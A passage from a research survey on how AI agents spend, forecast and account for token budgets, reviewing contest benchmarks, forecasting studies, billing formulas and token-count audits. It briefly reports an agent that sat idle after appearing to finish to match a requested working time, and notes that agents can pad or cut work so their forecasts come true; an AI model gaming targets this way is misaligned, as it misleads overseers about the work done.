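| GLM-5.2, mathematics | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.20 |
| GLM-5.2, programming | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 |
| GLM-5.2, abstract reasoning | 3.78 | 4.10 | 4.44 |
| Hy-3, mathematics | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| Hy-3, programming | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 |
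| Hy-3, abstract reasoning | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Both rules helped every model in programming, but results were mixed in the other subjects. Wang and colleagues suggest that programming benefits because compiling and testing code gives the agent useful feedback. A simpler explanation is the size of the budgets. These models had seven or eight actions in programming, enough to try all six problems. They had only two or three in the other subjects, so they could never satisfy the coverage rule and the checking limit could never take effect. Any difference between the last two columns in those subjects must therefore come from the instructions' wording or chance. These differences are as large as 0.4 problems per contest, so similar differences elsewhere in the table should be treated with caution.

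The improvement in programming is larger, and one pair of runs shows how it can happen. With seven actions and no rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used six on two of the six problems, never tried three others, and solved two in total. Under the coverage rule with the checking limit, it tried all six problems and solved four. The agent could have spread its actions this way without any information from the oracle.

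### Tokens, tests and hints from one pool

*Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a budget that covers outside information as well as tokens. In its contest environment, USACOArena, an agent has 20 million credits for 12 programming problems. The number of credits it uses for tokens depends on the model's price. Each test of its code uses 10 credits, and each hint uses 500 to 1,500, depending on whether it gives general strategy, textbook material or a solved example. Elapsed time can also use credits, but Zhou and colleagues switched this off when comparing models because network delays would have made the comparison unfair.

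Problems are worth 1, 2, 5 or 10 points, for a total of 54. At every turn, the agent sees its score and the credits it has used so far. The table compares the two best agents, both built on 2025 models, across four contests with five runs of each.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| Highest score | 19 | 29 |
| Credits used | 13.8 million | 4.7 million |
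| Points per million credits | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Credits used for hints | 2,500 | 1,100 |

Gemini attempted more problems and submitted more wrong answers, while GPT-5-Codex mostly submitted code that passed the first time. Gemini ranked higher in about 70% of the runs. Zhou and colleagues call its approach exploration, by which they mean attempting many problems, not gathering information before committing.

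GPT-5-Codex earned twice as many points per credit, but the rules barely rewarded this. Unspent credits only break ties, and according to the prompt, solving problems matters much more than saving credits. An agent should therefore keep spending as long as it has any chance of solving another problem. GPT-5-Codex left about three-quarters of its credits unused on average, which was a poor strategy in this contest but might suit a user who pays for every token.

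Zhou and colleagues also varied the rules of one contest, running each variant three times. Halving the credits lowered Gemini's score from 13.2 to 8.3, while doubling them gave 13.0. They conclude that ability rather than budget limits the best agents at the standard setting. This is plausible for Gemini, which used more than 10 million credits on average in the main contests. But GPT-5-Codex fell from 12.0 to 4.3 with either half or double the credits, and scored 5.7 when tests were free. Extra credits and free tests shouldn't make an agent worse, so its original 12.0 was probably lucky, and three runs are too few to measure effects of this size.

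Matches between two copies of Gemini also varied widely, and credits used had no simple relation to points. Zhou and colleagues found that the first problem an agent tried had a large influence. A copy that solved it went on to harder problems, while one that got stuck early used up credits and then became cautious.

The hints are the closest thing in these experiments to a search. Even the most expensive hint uses less than 0.01% of the budget, yet the top agents rarely bought any. Zhou and colleagues think the agents failed to recognise when they needed help. But making hints free did not raise either top agent's score, which suggests that the hints may instead have had little value of information, although the agents may still have ignored them. Qwen3-235B spent about 560,000 credits on hints per contest, enough for more than 370 of the most expensive ones, and averaged 1.6 points. A hint's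 listed price also leaves out the tokens used to read and reread it.

### From thinking to searching

Most of this evidence concerns how models ration thinking. Models can't get outside information in Fan and colleagues' exams or in R³-Bench without tools. With tools, R³-Bench doesn't count thinking toward the budget. In USACOArena, agents could spend credits on information, but the top two agents spent nearly all of theirs on tokens.

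The neglect of point values seems the result most likely to carry over to exploration. A token used on a search result leaves one fewer for other questions, just as a token used on reasoning does, and there is no obvious reason to expect a model that doesn't favour a 14-point question when reasoning to favour it when searching. The search experiment by Wu and colleagues is consistent with this, since models often failed to pick the most useful searches even when they kept closer to their budget.

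The tendency to keep going on the first question may carry over less well to search agents. In a single stretch of reasoning, nothing interrupts the model or shows it how many tokens remain. A search agent stops at every tool call, when the software can show it the remaining count. But the agent also has to allow for results of unknown length, and it may learn from one search that a question needs several more.

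A more direct test would give a model a search tool, one token budget with a visible balance, and a set of factual questions, some of which it can already answer. The evaluator would assign points to the questions at random, run the test, then swap the points between questions and run it again. A model that weighs opportunity cost should shift its searches towards the questions that gained points, except those it can already answer. The evaluator would compare each question only with itself, so would not need an oracle. Repeated runs would show whether the shift was larger than chance.

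## Whether models can predict their own token use

To choose which questions justify a search, a model needs a rough estimate of how many tokens each search will use. Suppose each token lowers the score by 0.0001 and a search would raise the expected score by 0.2 before that penalty. If the search uses 2,700 tokens, the penalty is 0.27, so the model should skip it. A model that predicts only 1,000 tokens will estimate the penalty at 0.1 and search anyway. Giving each token more weight in the decision would correct this error only if the model always underestimated token use by the same proportion.

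To choose between two equally useful searches, a model only has to predict which will use fewer tokens, and a habit learned in training may be good enough without an explicit forecast. Predicting the number of tokens matters more under a hard cap, because the model has to keep enough to write its answer.

### Replaying a run turn by turn

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether five models could forecast the rest of their own runs. Three of the tasks had token budgets: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; Search-R1, a set of questions that call for searching; and SWE-bench, where an agent fixes real software faults. The fourth, Warehouse, is a business simulation. The test works as follows:

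1. The model attempts a task without a budget, while the software records each turn and the tokens it used.
2. The software replays the recording up to a chosen turn, as though the model had just reached that point. It adds the token count so far and states a budget.
3. The model gives a lower and an upper limit for the tokens it still needs, or declares that finishing within the budget is impossible.
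4. The software compares this forecast with what happened in the rest of the recorded run.

Steps 2 to 4 apply to every turn except the last, so a run of ten turns can yield nine forecasts. If L and H are the limits of the interval and R is the number of tokens the run went on to use, the score is

S = max(0, 1 − (H − L)/R) if L ≤ R ≤ H, and S = 0 otherwise.

Lin and colleagues apply this score only to runs that succeeded, where a forecast of "impossible" also scores zero. Suppose a run used 1,000 tokens. An interval of 800 to 1,200 contains the true figure and is 400 tokens wide, so it scores 1 − 400/1,000 = 0.6. A narrower interval of 950 to 1,050 scores 0.9. Intervals of 700 to 950 and 400 to 1,600 both score zero, the first because it misses the true figure and the second because it is wider than 1,000 tokens.

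The formula can reward an exact guess more than a range that reflects the model's uncertainty. If a model assigns a 50% chance to the run using 1,000 tokens and a 50% chance to it using 2,000, an interval that covers both values earns 0.25 on average, while a guess of exactly 1,000 earns 0.5. The prompt didn't include the formula. It specified an interval as tight as possible that still covered the true figure, but it set no confidence level, so it is hard to say what share of the intervals should have contained the true figure.

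### What the forecasts got wrong

The table gives the share of tasks each model completed. The hit rate, in brackets, is the share of forecasts on successful runs that contained the true figure. Warehouse has no separate success rate.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% (30.3%) | 75.8% (23.1%) | 56.2% (46.4%) | (35.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% (22.3%) | 71.1% (36.5%) | 51.6% (45.1%) | (17.3%) |
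| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% (23.2%) | 53.9% (20.7%) | 39.1% (8.8%) | (50.2%) |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% (44.3%) | 68.0% (21.4%) | 35.2% (36.0%) | (24.7%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% (6.5%) | 35.2% (0.0%) | 7.0% (10.8%) | (17.3%) |

The paper also lists average scores, but these can't all come from the formula above. Gemini's hit rate on Sokoban is 8.8%, so its average could be at most 0.088, but the paper lists 0.313.

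Success at a task was only weakly related to how well a model predicted its token use. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between success and the quality of the estimates, but they describe it in one place as a correlation with hit rates and in another as a correlation with yes-or-no predictions of success. The 15 pairs of success and hit rates in the table give a correlation of about 0.44, which falls close to zero without the three pairs from Qwen, which did badly on both measures.

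In all 20 combinations of model and task, forecasts that missed were more often too low than too high. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, and report that weaker models were more optimistic. The wording of the prompt may also contribute, because it asks how many tokens the model still needs, while the score depends on how many the recorded run used. An agent without a token budget may use more than it needs, so a model that correctly estimated the necessary amount would still look optimistic.

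Models were also slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Some of these predictions may have been reasonable, because predicting success makes sense when a run has a 60% chance of succeeding, even though four in ten such runs will fail. But on Search-R1, three of the five models never correctly predicted failure.

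Lin and colleagues then calculated the effect of stopping each run at the first forecast of "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings ranged from 42% to 91% on Warehouse but only from 0% to 19% on Search-R1. The overall figures also obscure some harmful false alarms. GPT-5.2 wrongly forecast "impossible" 176 times on Warehouse's 64 feasible runs. With ten forecasts per run, the rule would have stopped at least 18 of the 64.

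Training improved the yes-or-no predictions much more than the intervals. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, judged feasibility correctly in 25.5% of Sokoban cases before training and about 90% afterwards. Lin and colleagues conclude that it already had the ability. But half the cases were feasible, so guessing would have scored 50%, and much of the gain may come from learning to answer in the required form. The model's intervals contained the true figure 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after two stages of training. Lin and colleagues call 47% a ceiling, but this applies only to one model, one task and fairly narrow intervals. Another version of the model reached 97% on the same puzzles by giving intervals about 2,000 tokens wide, under a budget of 2,500. After training on other tasks, the intervals contained the true figure 57% of the time on Search-R1 and 79% on Warehouse.

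### Tokens, money and time

Lin and colleagues distinguish between internal and external budgets. An internal budget covers the model's own computation, which they measure in tokens. An external budget covers what its actions consume in the world, such as money, time or stock. A search draws on both budgets if the search engine charges a fee.

In Warehouse, which tests external budgets, the agent runs a manufacturing firm for about 22 weeks, ordering goods and borrowing money to meet demand taken from a real distributor's records. It must forecast how much money it will spend, how many weeks it will need and how much storage space its stock will occupy. These budgets conflict, since more stock can raise sales but takes up warehouse space.

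The results don't show that the use of external resources is easier to forecast than token use. Hit rates averaged 29% in Warehouse and 25% on the token tasks, and models tended to underestimate in both. Lin and colleagues also compared the models with a simple projection that assumes use continues at its average rate so far. If a firm has spent $200,000 after four of twelve turns, the projection puts the remainder at $400,000. The models mostly beat this method for storage space, especially early on, but not consistently for money. There is no such comparison for tokens, and Warehouse differs from the other tasks in too many ways to isolate the effect of the budget type. A better test would ask models to forecast both token use and external resource use in the same run.

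Models underestimate their token use but often overestimate their running time. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that GPT-5's typical estimate of its time to complete a task was about six times too long, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times too long. Garikaparthi attributes this to models learning from text how long tasks take people, without being able to observe their own speed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested three newer agents, including GPT-6 Astra, and also found that time forecasts were mostly too high. General optimism therefore can't explain why models underestimate their token use.

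### Why searches are hard to forecast

BAGEN counts only the new tokens in each turn. An operator's bill also includes earlier text that is resent, which is harder to predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight coding agents, which could inspect the code first, to forecast their total input and output before fixing 500 software faults. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. Every model underestimated its use. Input forecasts were usually worse than output forecasts and stayed low even when actual input ran into the millions.

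A later study, *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), adapted the same forecasting prompt to four kinds of task. The table shows GPT-5.4's average error when it forecast its token use before starting a task, as a share of average token use.

| Task | Average tokens used | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about long documents | 771,200 | 4% |
| Knowledge questions | 50,600 | 15% |
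| Software repairs | 475,600 | 32% |
| Questions that call for searching | 53,500 | 69% |

Token use on long-document tasks is predictable because the document makes up nearly all the input and its length is known at the start. In search tasks, the number of searches and the amount of text they will return are not known in advance. Models may therefore be least able to forecast their token use on the tasks that involve the most exploration. Part of the error comes from variation between runs of the same task, which can use very different numbers of tokens.

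Models also understated their uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues asked models for ranges that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. Ranges given at the start contained it 52.7% of the time, and ranges given during a run contained it 77.0% of the time. Seeing part of the run helped on average, but not in every case. In BAGEN, using forecasts from every turn instead of only the first raised Gemini's feasibility score on Sokoban by 21.9 points but lowered Qwen's on SWE-bench by 12.5 points.

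### What replay leaves out

Lin and colleagues collect forecasts outside the run because forecasting uses tokens, which would otherwise be counted with those used for the task. This makes the forecasts easier to score but leaves out tokens that an agent would have to use in practice. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many tokens on forecasts as on the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many on forecasts as on the tasks.

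Forecasting token use itself takes tokens, which can cancel the savings from stopping early. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 software repairs by GPT-5.4 under seven budgets and counted the tokens used for forecasting.

| Stopping rule | Tokens per run | Of which forecasting | Runs that reached their recorded end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the budget | 215,100 | 0 | 59.9% |
| Stop when the model forecasts an overrun | 300,100 | 166,000 | 44.1% |
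| Stop when a small trained predictor forecasts an overrun | 173,000 | 0 | 59.9% |

Asking the model to forecast its own token use took about 40% more tokens than setting a plain cap, and fewer runs finished. A shorter prompt or fewer forecasts might reverse this result. BAGEN reports token savings without subtracting the tokens used for forecasts, so these are not net savings.

Replay also prevents a forecast from changing what the agent does. An agent that predicts an overrun might then shorten its plan, but BAGEN can't measure this because the rest of the run is already fixed. Lin and colleagues leave forecasting during the run to future work. They also ran the models with little or no thinking, so the results don't show how well a model could forecast if it reasoned at length.

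*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes forecasting part of the run. Its prompt tells the agent, which can see its token balance, to state how many tokens the next step will use and then keep to that number. The tokens spent on forecasting count against the agent's budget, but the forecast's accuracy is harder to interpret because the agent can make it come true by padding its work or cutting it short. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko observed something similar when they asked agents to work for a set time. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, but in 14 of the 158 runs they reviewed, it had sat idle after appearing to finish.

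### Failing to forecast and failing to care

An agent that uses too many tokens may have misjudged how many it would need, or it may have given no weight to saving them. BAGEN can't distinguish the two. In 124 of GPT-5.2's 215 failed runs, the model judged the task impossible in at least one forecast made on replay, although the recorded agent had kept working. The agent may have been indifferent to token use, but nobody had asked it for a forecast during the run or given it a reason to save tokens. A better test would include forecasts during the run and a small reward for stopping. An agent that declared the task impossible and still continued would then be ignoring its own forecast.

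Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, separated bad forecasts from disregard for penalties, though their models forecast success rather than token use. They offered models coding contracts that paid $1 for success and deducted $1 for failure. Each model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. The models could complete about half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but they lost money because those estimates were too high.

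The same approach would work for tokens. In the example at the start of this section, the search raises the expected score by 0.2 and adds 2,700 tokens. Two models might both search when they shouldn't, one because it predicts the search will add only 1,000 tokens and the other because token use doesn't affect its decision. Changing the price per token or giving the models the true token count would distinguish the two cases.

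| Condition | Model that weighs cost but expects 1,000 tokens | Model that ignores cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 per token | Searches | Searches |
| 0.0003 per token | Declines, because it expects a cost of 0.3 | Searches |
| 0.0001 per token, with the true figure in the prompt | Declines, because the cost is 0.27 | Searches |

Giving the model the true figure is the safer test, because its stated forecast may not guide its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tested this with probabilities in medical diagnosis and found that stated probabilities often didn't capture all the information that influenced the models' choices, although the gap was small for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that choices varied with stated beliefs but didn't always switch at the threshold given in the instructions.

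A model's internal activity may also contain information about length that is missing from its stated predictions. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained a linear formula to estimate the remaining length of a response from this activity. The formula did better than statistical baselines, and its estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average when the model wrote a word such as "Wait" and began to reconsider. However, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found little foresight about later reasoning in models' internal activity, and warns that features of the task can make length look predictable. For instance, in one of its tasks the length of the reasoning follows the length of the input. Neither result covers the text that a future search will return.

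Bad forecasting can't fully explain overspending. The models in Wu and colleagues' experiment overspent even though the prompt stated the exact price of each search, so they didn't have to forecast it.

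## Which tokens to count

Experiments with token budgets count tokens differently. BAGEN counts only the new tokens in each turn, the BOSS ledger counts every token of every request, and Nolasque and colleagues count an input token as 0.17 of an output token. Under each rule, some ways of gathering information use less of the budget than others. The choice of rule can therefore change which model appears economical and how a model should act to be economical.

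### The bill for one run

An operator who pays by the token usually pays three different prices. Let I be the total input of a run, H the part of that input that the provider reads from its cache, and O the output, including reasoning. If uncached input, cached input and output cost p, q and r dollars per million tokens, the bill is

[p(I − H) + qH + rO] / 1,000,000.

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for coding agents that write programs to play games. The agent, Codex running GPT-6 Astra, writes a program, tests it in the game and revises it. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), where two teams of units fight each other, agents that could read the game's source code used an average of 12.74 million input tokens per scenario, 12.59 million of them from the cache, and 0.062 million output tokens. The prices were $10, $1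 and $50.

| | Tokens (millions) | Share of tokens | Cost | Share of bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 0.146 | 1.1% | $1.46 | 8.5% |
| Cached input | 12.592 | 98.4% | $12.59 | 73.5% |
| Output | 0.062 | 0.5% | $3.08 | 18.0% |
| Total | 12.799 | 100% | $17.13 | 100% |

Counting only output tokens would leave out 82% of this bill. Counting all tokens equally would give too much weight to re-reading, which accounts for almost all of them.

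Ordinary use of coding agents produces a similar mix of tokens. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which came to nearly a billion tokens. Cache reads made up 94.75% of them, cache writes 4.87% and output 0.36%. Cache writes are new input that the model processes and the provider then stores. Anthropic's interface reports them separately, and its field for input tokens covers only the remaining input, which was 0.017% of the total. A script that added up the input and output fields would therefore record 0.38% of the tokens.

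Sources disagree on how much weight a cached token deserves. At the prices above, it costs a tenth as much as a fresh one. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) lists fresh tokens and cache reads in separate columns, on the grounds that re-reading takes much less computing than its volume suggests. Vartziotis and colleagues point out that the model still has to read the whole stored context for every token it generates. For a typical request, with about 153,000 cached tokens and 389 output tokens, they estimate that re-reading uses 3.7 watt-hours, while processing the same text afresh would use 13. By that estimate, a cached token takes 28% as much energy as a fresh one, nearly three times the price ratio. Nobody has validated the estimate on contexts this long, so price is still the better-grounded weight for an operator's bill.

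### Rankings that depend on the count

Ji, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedExploreGym*, tested 12 models on 307 tasks in simulated buildings and streets, such as finding a person and passing on what they said. Gemini 4 Argon used more input tokens per task than Qwen3.8-Max (an average of 3,144,000 against 1,423,000) but fewer output tokens (30,000 against 91,000). Qwen used the most output tokens of the 12 models but ranked eighth for input.

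Even with a weighted total, which of the two models used more depends on how much of the input was cached. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, Gemini's tokens would cost about 75% more than Qwen's if none of the input were cached, while Qwen's would cost about 28% more if all of it were. The costs are equal when about 92% of the input is cached. The cached share was 99% in the SMAC runs, but Ji and colleagues don't report theirs. In practice, the two models also have different prices and tokenizers.

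An experiment on checking actions shows the same problem within a single model. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compares three agents on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and shopping apps. ReAct acts without checking. ACCORD looks for evidence that an action is right before carrying it out, while BLACKSWAN lists ways the action could be wrong and looks for evidence of each. Both searches count as exploration in this report because the agents read messages, notes and records before committing to an action. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-27B on the harder set of tasks.

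| Agent | Thinking | Tasks completed | Tokens generated | Cost of input and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Off | 48.0% | 2,200 | $0.044 |
| ReAct | On | 58.4% | 3,600 | $0.047 |
| ACCORD | Off | 55.0% | 4,900 | $0.112 |
| ACCORD | On | 63.5% | 10,500 | $0.130 |
| BLACKSWAN | Off | 81.5% | 7,300 | $0.366 |
| BLACKSWAN | On | 84.7% | 22,900 | $0.447 |

BLACKSWAN without thinking generated 30% fewer tokens than ACCORD with thinking but cost 2.8 times as much, because it sent far more input to the model. Oh and colleagues write that generated tokens and cost rank the agents identically and that caching therefore doesn't affect the comparison. For this model, the rankings match only if thinking is on for every agent or off for every agent. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, they differ even then. ACCORD generated more tokens than BLACKSWAN (109,400 against 96,000) but cost less ($0.27 against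 $0.36). Those costs include no discount for cached input. If cached input were a tenth of the normal price, the two would cost the same with about 90% of the input cached, and ACCORD would cost more with a higher share cached.

The counting rule also changes what a model should do. Suppose an agent can settle a doubt by thinking for 1,000 tokens, or by running a search with a 40-token query and a 2,000-token result. If only output counts, the search uses 40 tokens, far fewer than thinking. If all tokens count equally, it uses 2,040, about twice as many as thinking. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the search costs 2.2 cents and the thinking costs 5 cents. But if the agent makes 50 more requests with the result still in its prompt, re-reading it adds 10 cents, and thinking is cheaper as long as the software drops the reasoning after the step. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model weighs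 its token use has to tell it which rule applies, because the sensible choice depends on the rule.

### Reasoning's share of the bill

Published figures for reasoning's share of the bill differ widely, mostly because they describe different kinds of run. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) collected 151 model runs on seven benchmarks, in which a model receives one question and gives one answer. In runs with reasoning, the reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the total cost of input, reasoning and answer, and more than 99% in several runs. The share also rises with the effort setting. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 76.7% at high effort to 85.5% at extra-high effort.

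These shares are to be expected when the prompt and answer are both short. At the prices above, a 200-token question, 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token answer cost 15.7 cents, including 15 cents for the reasoning.

Long agent runs are different because the software resends the growing context with every request, while the model generates each piece of reasoning only once. In the SMAC runs, all output made up 18% of the bill, so reasoning was at most 18%. Bai and colleagues likewise found that input drove the cost of agentic coding, even with caching. Turning thinking on in BLACKSWAN, one of Oh and colleagues' agents, tripled the number of tokens it generated but raised its cost by only 22%, although a cache discount on the input would make that percentage larger.

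The cost of reasoning also depends on whether the software keeps it. Wani and colleagues note that reasoning which stays hidden adds to the cost and the delay but need not lengthen later prompts, whereas reasoning that the software keeps becomes input for every later step. If the software keeps a million reasoning tokens, they cost $50 as output, $10 when they first return as input, and $1 for each request after that. After 100 requests that include them as input, the total is $159, about three times the original cost. An agent that reasons at length early in a run may therefore spend far more than its count of reasoning tokens suggests.

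### Counts of text that nobody can read

All of this assumes that the count of reasoning tokens is correct, but users of many commercial models have to trust the provider's count. According to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), major providers offer at most a summary of the reasoning, and users can't count the original tokens from a summary.

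*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes two ways a dishonest provider could exploit this. The provider could increase the number of hidden tokens without necessarily improving the answer (token inflation) or, in agent services, increase the number of hidden model calls (call inflation). Researchers have proposed several audits for token counts. In *CoIn* (2025), a trusted third party checks the count against a tree of numerical fingerprints of the hidden tokens and tests whether the hidden text is relevant to the answer. This method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. *Predictive Auditing* instead estimates how long the reasoning should have been. But *Token Inflation* (2026) attacked three recent audit methods and showed how a provider could inflate its counts undetected. It concludes that a count is trustworthy only when tied to independently verifiable evidence of the computation.

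*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system, called TokenProv. Agents often reach a model through a broker, a company that passes requests on to providers. A broker could bill one call twice and leave out another, even if every receipt were genuine. In TokenProv, both parties sign each handover of a request, and an auditor matches every call that a provider accepted to exactly one receipt. The receipt lists separate counts for newly processed input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and output. TokenProv added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, and its auditor rejected all 1,600 fraudulent queries in a test. It works only if the provider takes part, so an evaluator can't impose it.

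An accurate count can mislead as well. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, studied providers that secretly make a model write more, for example by adding a hidden instruction. All the extra text reaches the user, so the reported number is correct. Their audit sends each question twice, once as it stands and once with a request for a longer answer. An unmanipulated model writes much more the second time, while one already made to write at length adds little. The audit flagged 7 of 15 commercial services, and its false-positive rate was below 2% in earlier tests on open models. A flag doesn't prove intent, since a service might add such an instruction to get better answers. Whatever the motive, the model will appear wasteful in an evaluation because of something the service did. Evaluators can avoid both problems by running an open model on their own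 machines, where the serving software counts the tokens.

### How much of the thinking is exploration

Even a trusted token count doesn't show what the reasoning was for. An agent that has to date a film might find a page giving 1995, then reason that the page refers to the American release, that a festival showing could have come earlier, that a list of festival programmes would settle the matter, and that 1994 is the likelier answer meanwhile. This reasoning interprets a result, plans the next search and works towards the answer. There is no correct way to divide its tokens among the three, so nobody can tell from the total how many were used for exploration.

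One approach is to divide the text at visible markers, as Fan and colleagues did when they split exam reasoning at the question labels. This needs only one run and works tolerably for finding out which question received the tokens. Exploration has no such labels. An evaluator could assign all the text between a search result and the next action to the search, but the model might have produced much of that reasoning without the search. The approach also can't be used if the provider hides the reasoning.

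The alternative is to run the task twice, adding or removing one source of information, and compare the total token counts. Suppose an agent without a search tool reasons for 900 tokens before it answers. With the tool, it writes a 60-token query, reads a 400-token result and reasons for 500 tokens. Dividing the tokens by markers would attribute between 460 and 960 of them to the search, depending on how much of the reasoning was included. Comparing the totals shows that the search added only 60 tokens, because it replaced 400 tokens of reasoning.

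Zhang and colleagues' game experiments have this form, since they ran the same agent with and without the source code of each game.

| Group of games | Cost with source code | Cost without |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC (team combat) | $17.13 | $18.55 |
| MPE (cooperating particles) | $26.17 | $9.88 |
| MiniGrid (grid puzzles) | $0.91 | $0.47 |
| Box2D (landing and walking) | $13.93 | $8.17 |

Access to the code slightly reduced the cost in SMAC and multiplied it by 2.6 in MPE. The $16 increase in MPE measures the whole effect of having the code, including what the agents did after reading it. The agents kept developing until they reached a target or the software stopped them, so the code may have changed how long they continued. With only three sessions per condition, chance may also account for part of the difference.

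A comparison is cleaner if the two runs share a beginning. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,864 recorded agent runs up to a chosen step, inserted one message of advice and let the agent continue to the end. They did this at every step but the last, with four kinds of advice, which produced about 82,000 continuations. They measure cost as the extra steps the agent takes because of the message, plus the tokens used to write the message, converted into steps. When advice arrives during a run, they subtract the number of steps the original run had left at that point.

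An evaluator could measure a search's effect on token use in the same way, by inserting the search result in some continuations and withholding it from others. Each version needs several repetitions, because token use varies by chance. In Bai and colleagues' coding runs, the most expensive of four attempts at the same problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Repeating the original run from the chosen step, with nothing inserted, would show how much token use differs by chance alone.

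Paired runs can undercount exploration when sources overlap. If an agent can find a fact either by searching the web or by reading a file, removing either source may leave the token total unchanged, because the agent uses the other one. Each source then appears to add no tokens, although finding the fact did take some. Paired runs therefore measure how many tokens one source adds when the others are available. That is the relevant figure for choosing an agent's next step, but the figures for each source don't add up to the total used for exploration.

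### Work that escapes the count

Some models do part of their reasoning without producing any text. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal state back into itself for a number of rounds before it starts to write. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic K-Head*, warn against using the number of rounds as the cost, because a model that does less hidden work may write more afterwards. They count

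C = K + S + T,

where K is the number of latent rounds, S the number of special tokens that mark the latent stage and T the number of text tokens that follow. In one of their examples the model chose a single latent round and then wrote 28 tokens, including three steps of calculation, so the total was 1 + 2 + 28 = 31. Treating a round as equal to a token is reasonable, since each takes roughly one pass through the model. A budget that counted only text would make the latent rounds free.

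The formula also gives a fairer test of whether a model benefits from choosing its own amount of latent reasoning. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to choose K for each school mathematics problem. It reached 54.4% accuracy and averaged 12.0 on the formula, while a version that always used six rounds reached 52.3% and averaged 15.2. Of the 629 problems that the fixed version got wrong, it could solve 138 with fewer rounds and only 30 with more.

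An evaluation may also leave answer tokens out of the count, as Fan and colleagues' exams did with their separate answering step. The model can keep reasoning in such a step unless the evaluator limits its length.

Token counts can leave out the work done by tools. In EmbodiedExploreGym, an agent that wants to approach an object draws a box around it in the current view. A separate vision model then picks out the object, and software calculates its distance and plans a path. The token figures cover only the model under test, so they omit all of this computing. That suits a study of planning, but it would distort a comparison with an agent that had to work out the route itself. R³-Bench has a similar gap, since reading a file there doesn't count as an action. Xie and colleagues count each search as a flat 500 tokens, which is a crude remedy but at least prevents the agent from treating searches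 as if they used no tokens.

Helper models are easy to overlook because their calls may be recorded elsewhere. In the Claude Code sessions that Vartziotis and colleagues studied, the main agent handed 123 subtasks to subagents, each with its own context. The main log included only the last internal call of each subagent, which understated their tokens by a factor of ten. The 106 subtasks that the main agent waited for involved 1,334 calls. Simply adding up the logged tokens can also count some calls several times, because Claude Code repeats a reply's token count for each part of the reply and begins a resumed session with a copy of the old one.

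In that project, correcting the subagent figures changed the estimated energy use by only about 5%, because the main agent did most of the work. The error would matter much more under a token budget. If an agent sent subagents to explore, only about a tenth of their tokens would count against its budget, so delegating would make it appear to use fewer tokens than it did. Oh and colleagues avoid this by adding up every model call in a run, including those that check the agent's actions. *Agentic-imodels* had to estimate its helper calls instead, at 1,050 tokens each. That may be accurate enough for a yearly bill, but with a flat rate there is no way to tell whether an agent kept its helpers' work short.

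## Comparing token costs across models and with money

Suppose one agent uses 20,000 tokens on a task and another, built on a different model, uses 30,000. Even if both counts are complete and accurate, the second agent may have processed less text, used less computation and cost less money, because the amount of each per token varies.

### What varies from token to token

Each model family tends to have its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. For numbers and emoji, the most compact tokenizer fitted twice as many characters into a token as the least compact. For the other kinds, including essays and code, the difference was about 20% to 50%. The rule of thumb of 75 words per 100 tokens was also inaccurate. Across the 10,000 most common English words, DeepSeek's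 and Mistral's tokenizers averaged closer to 60.

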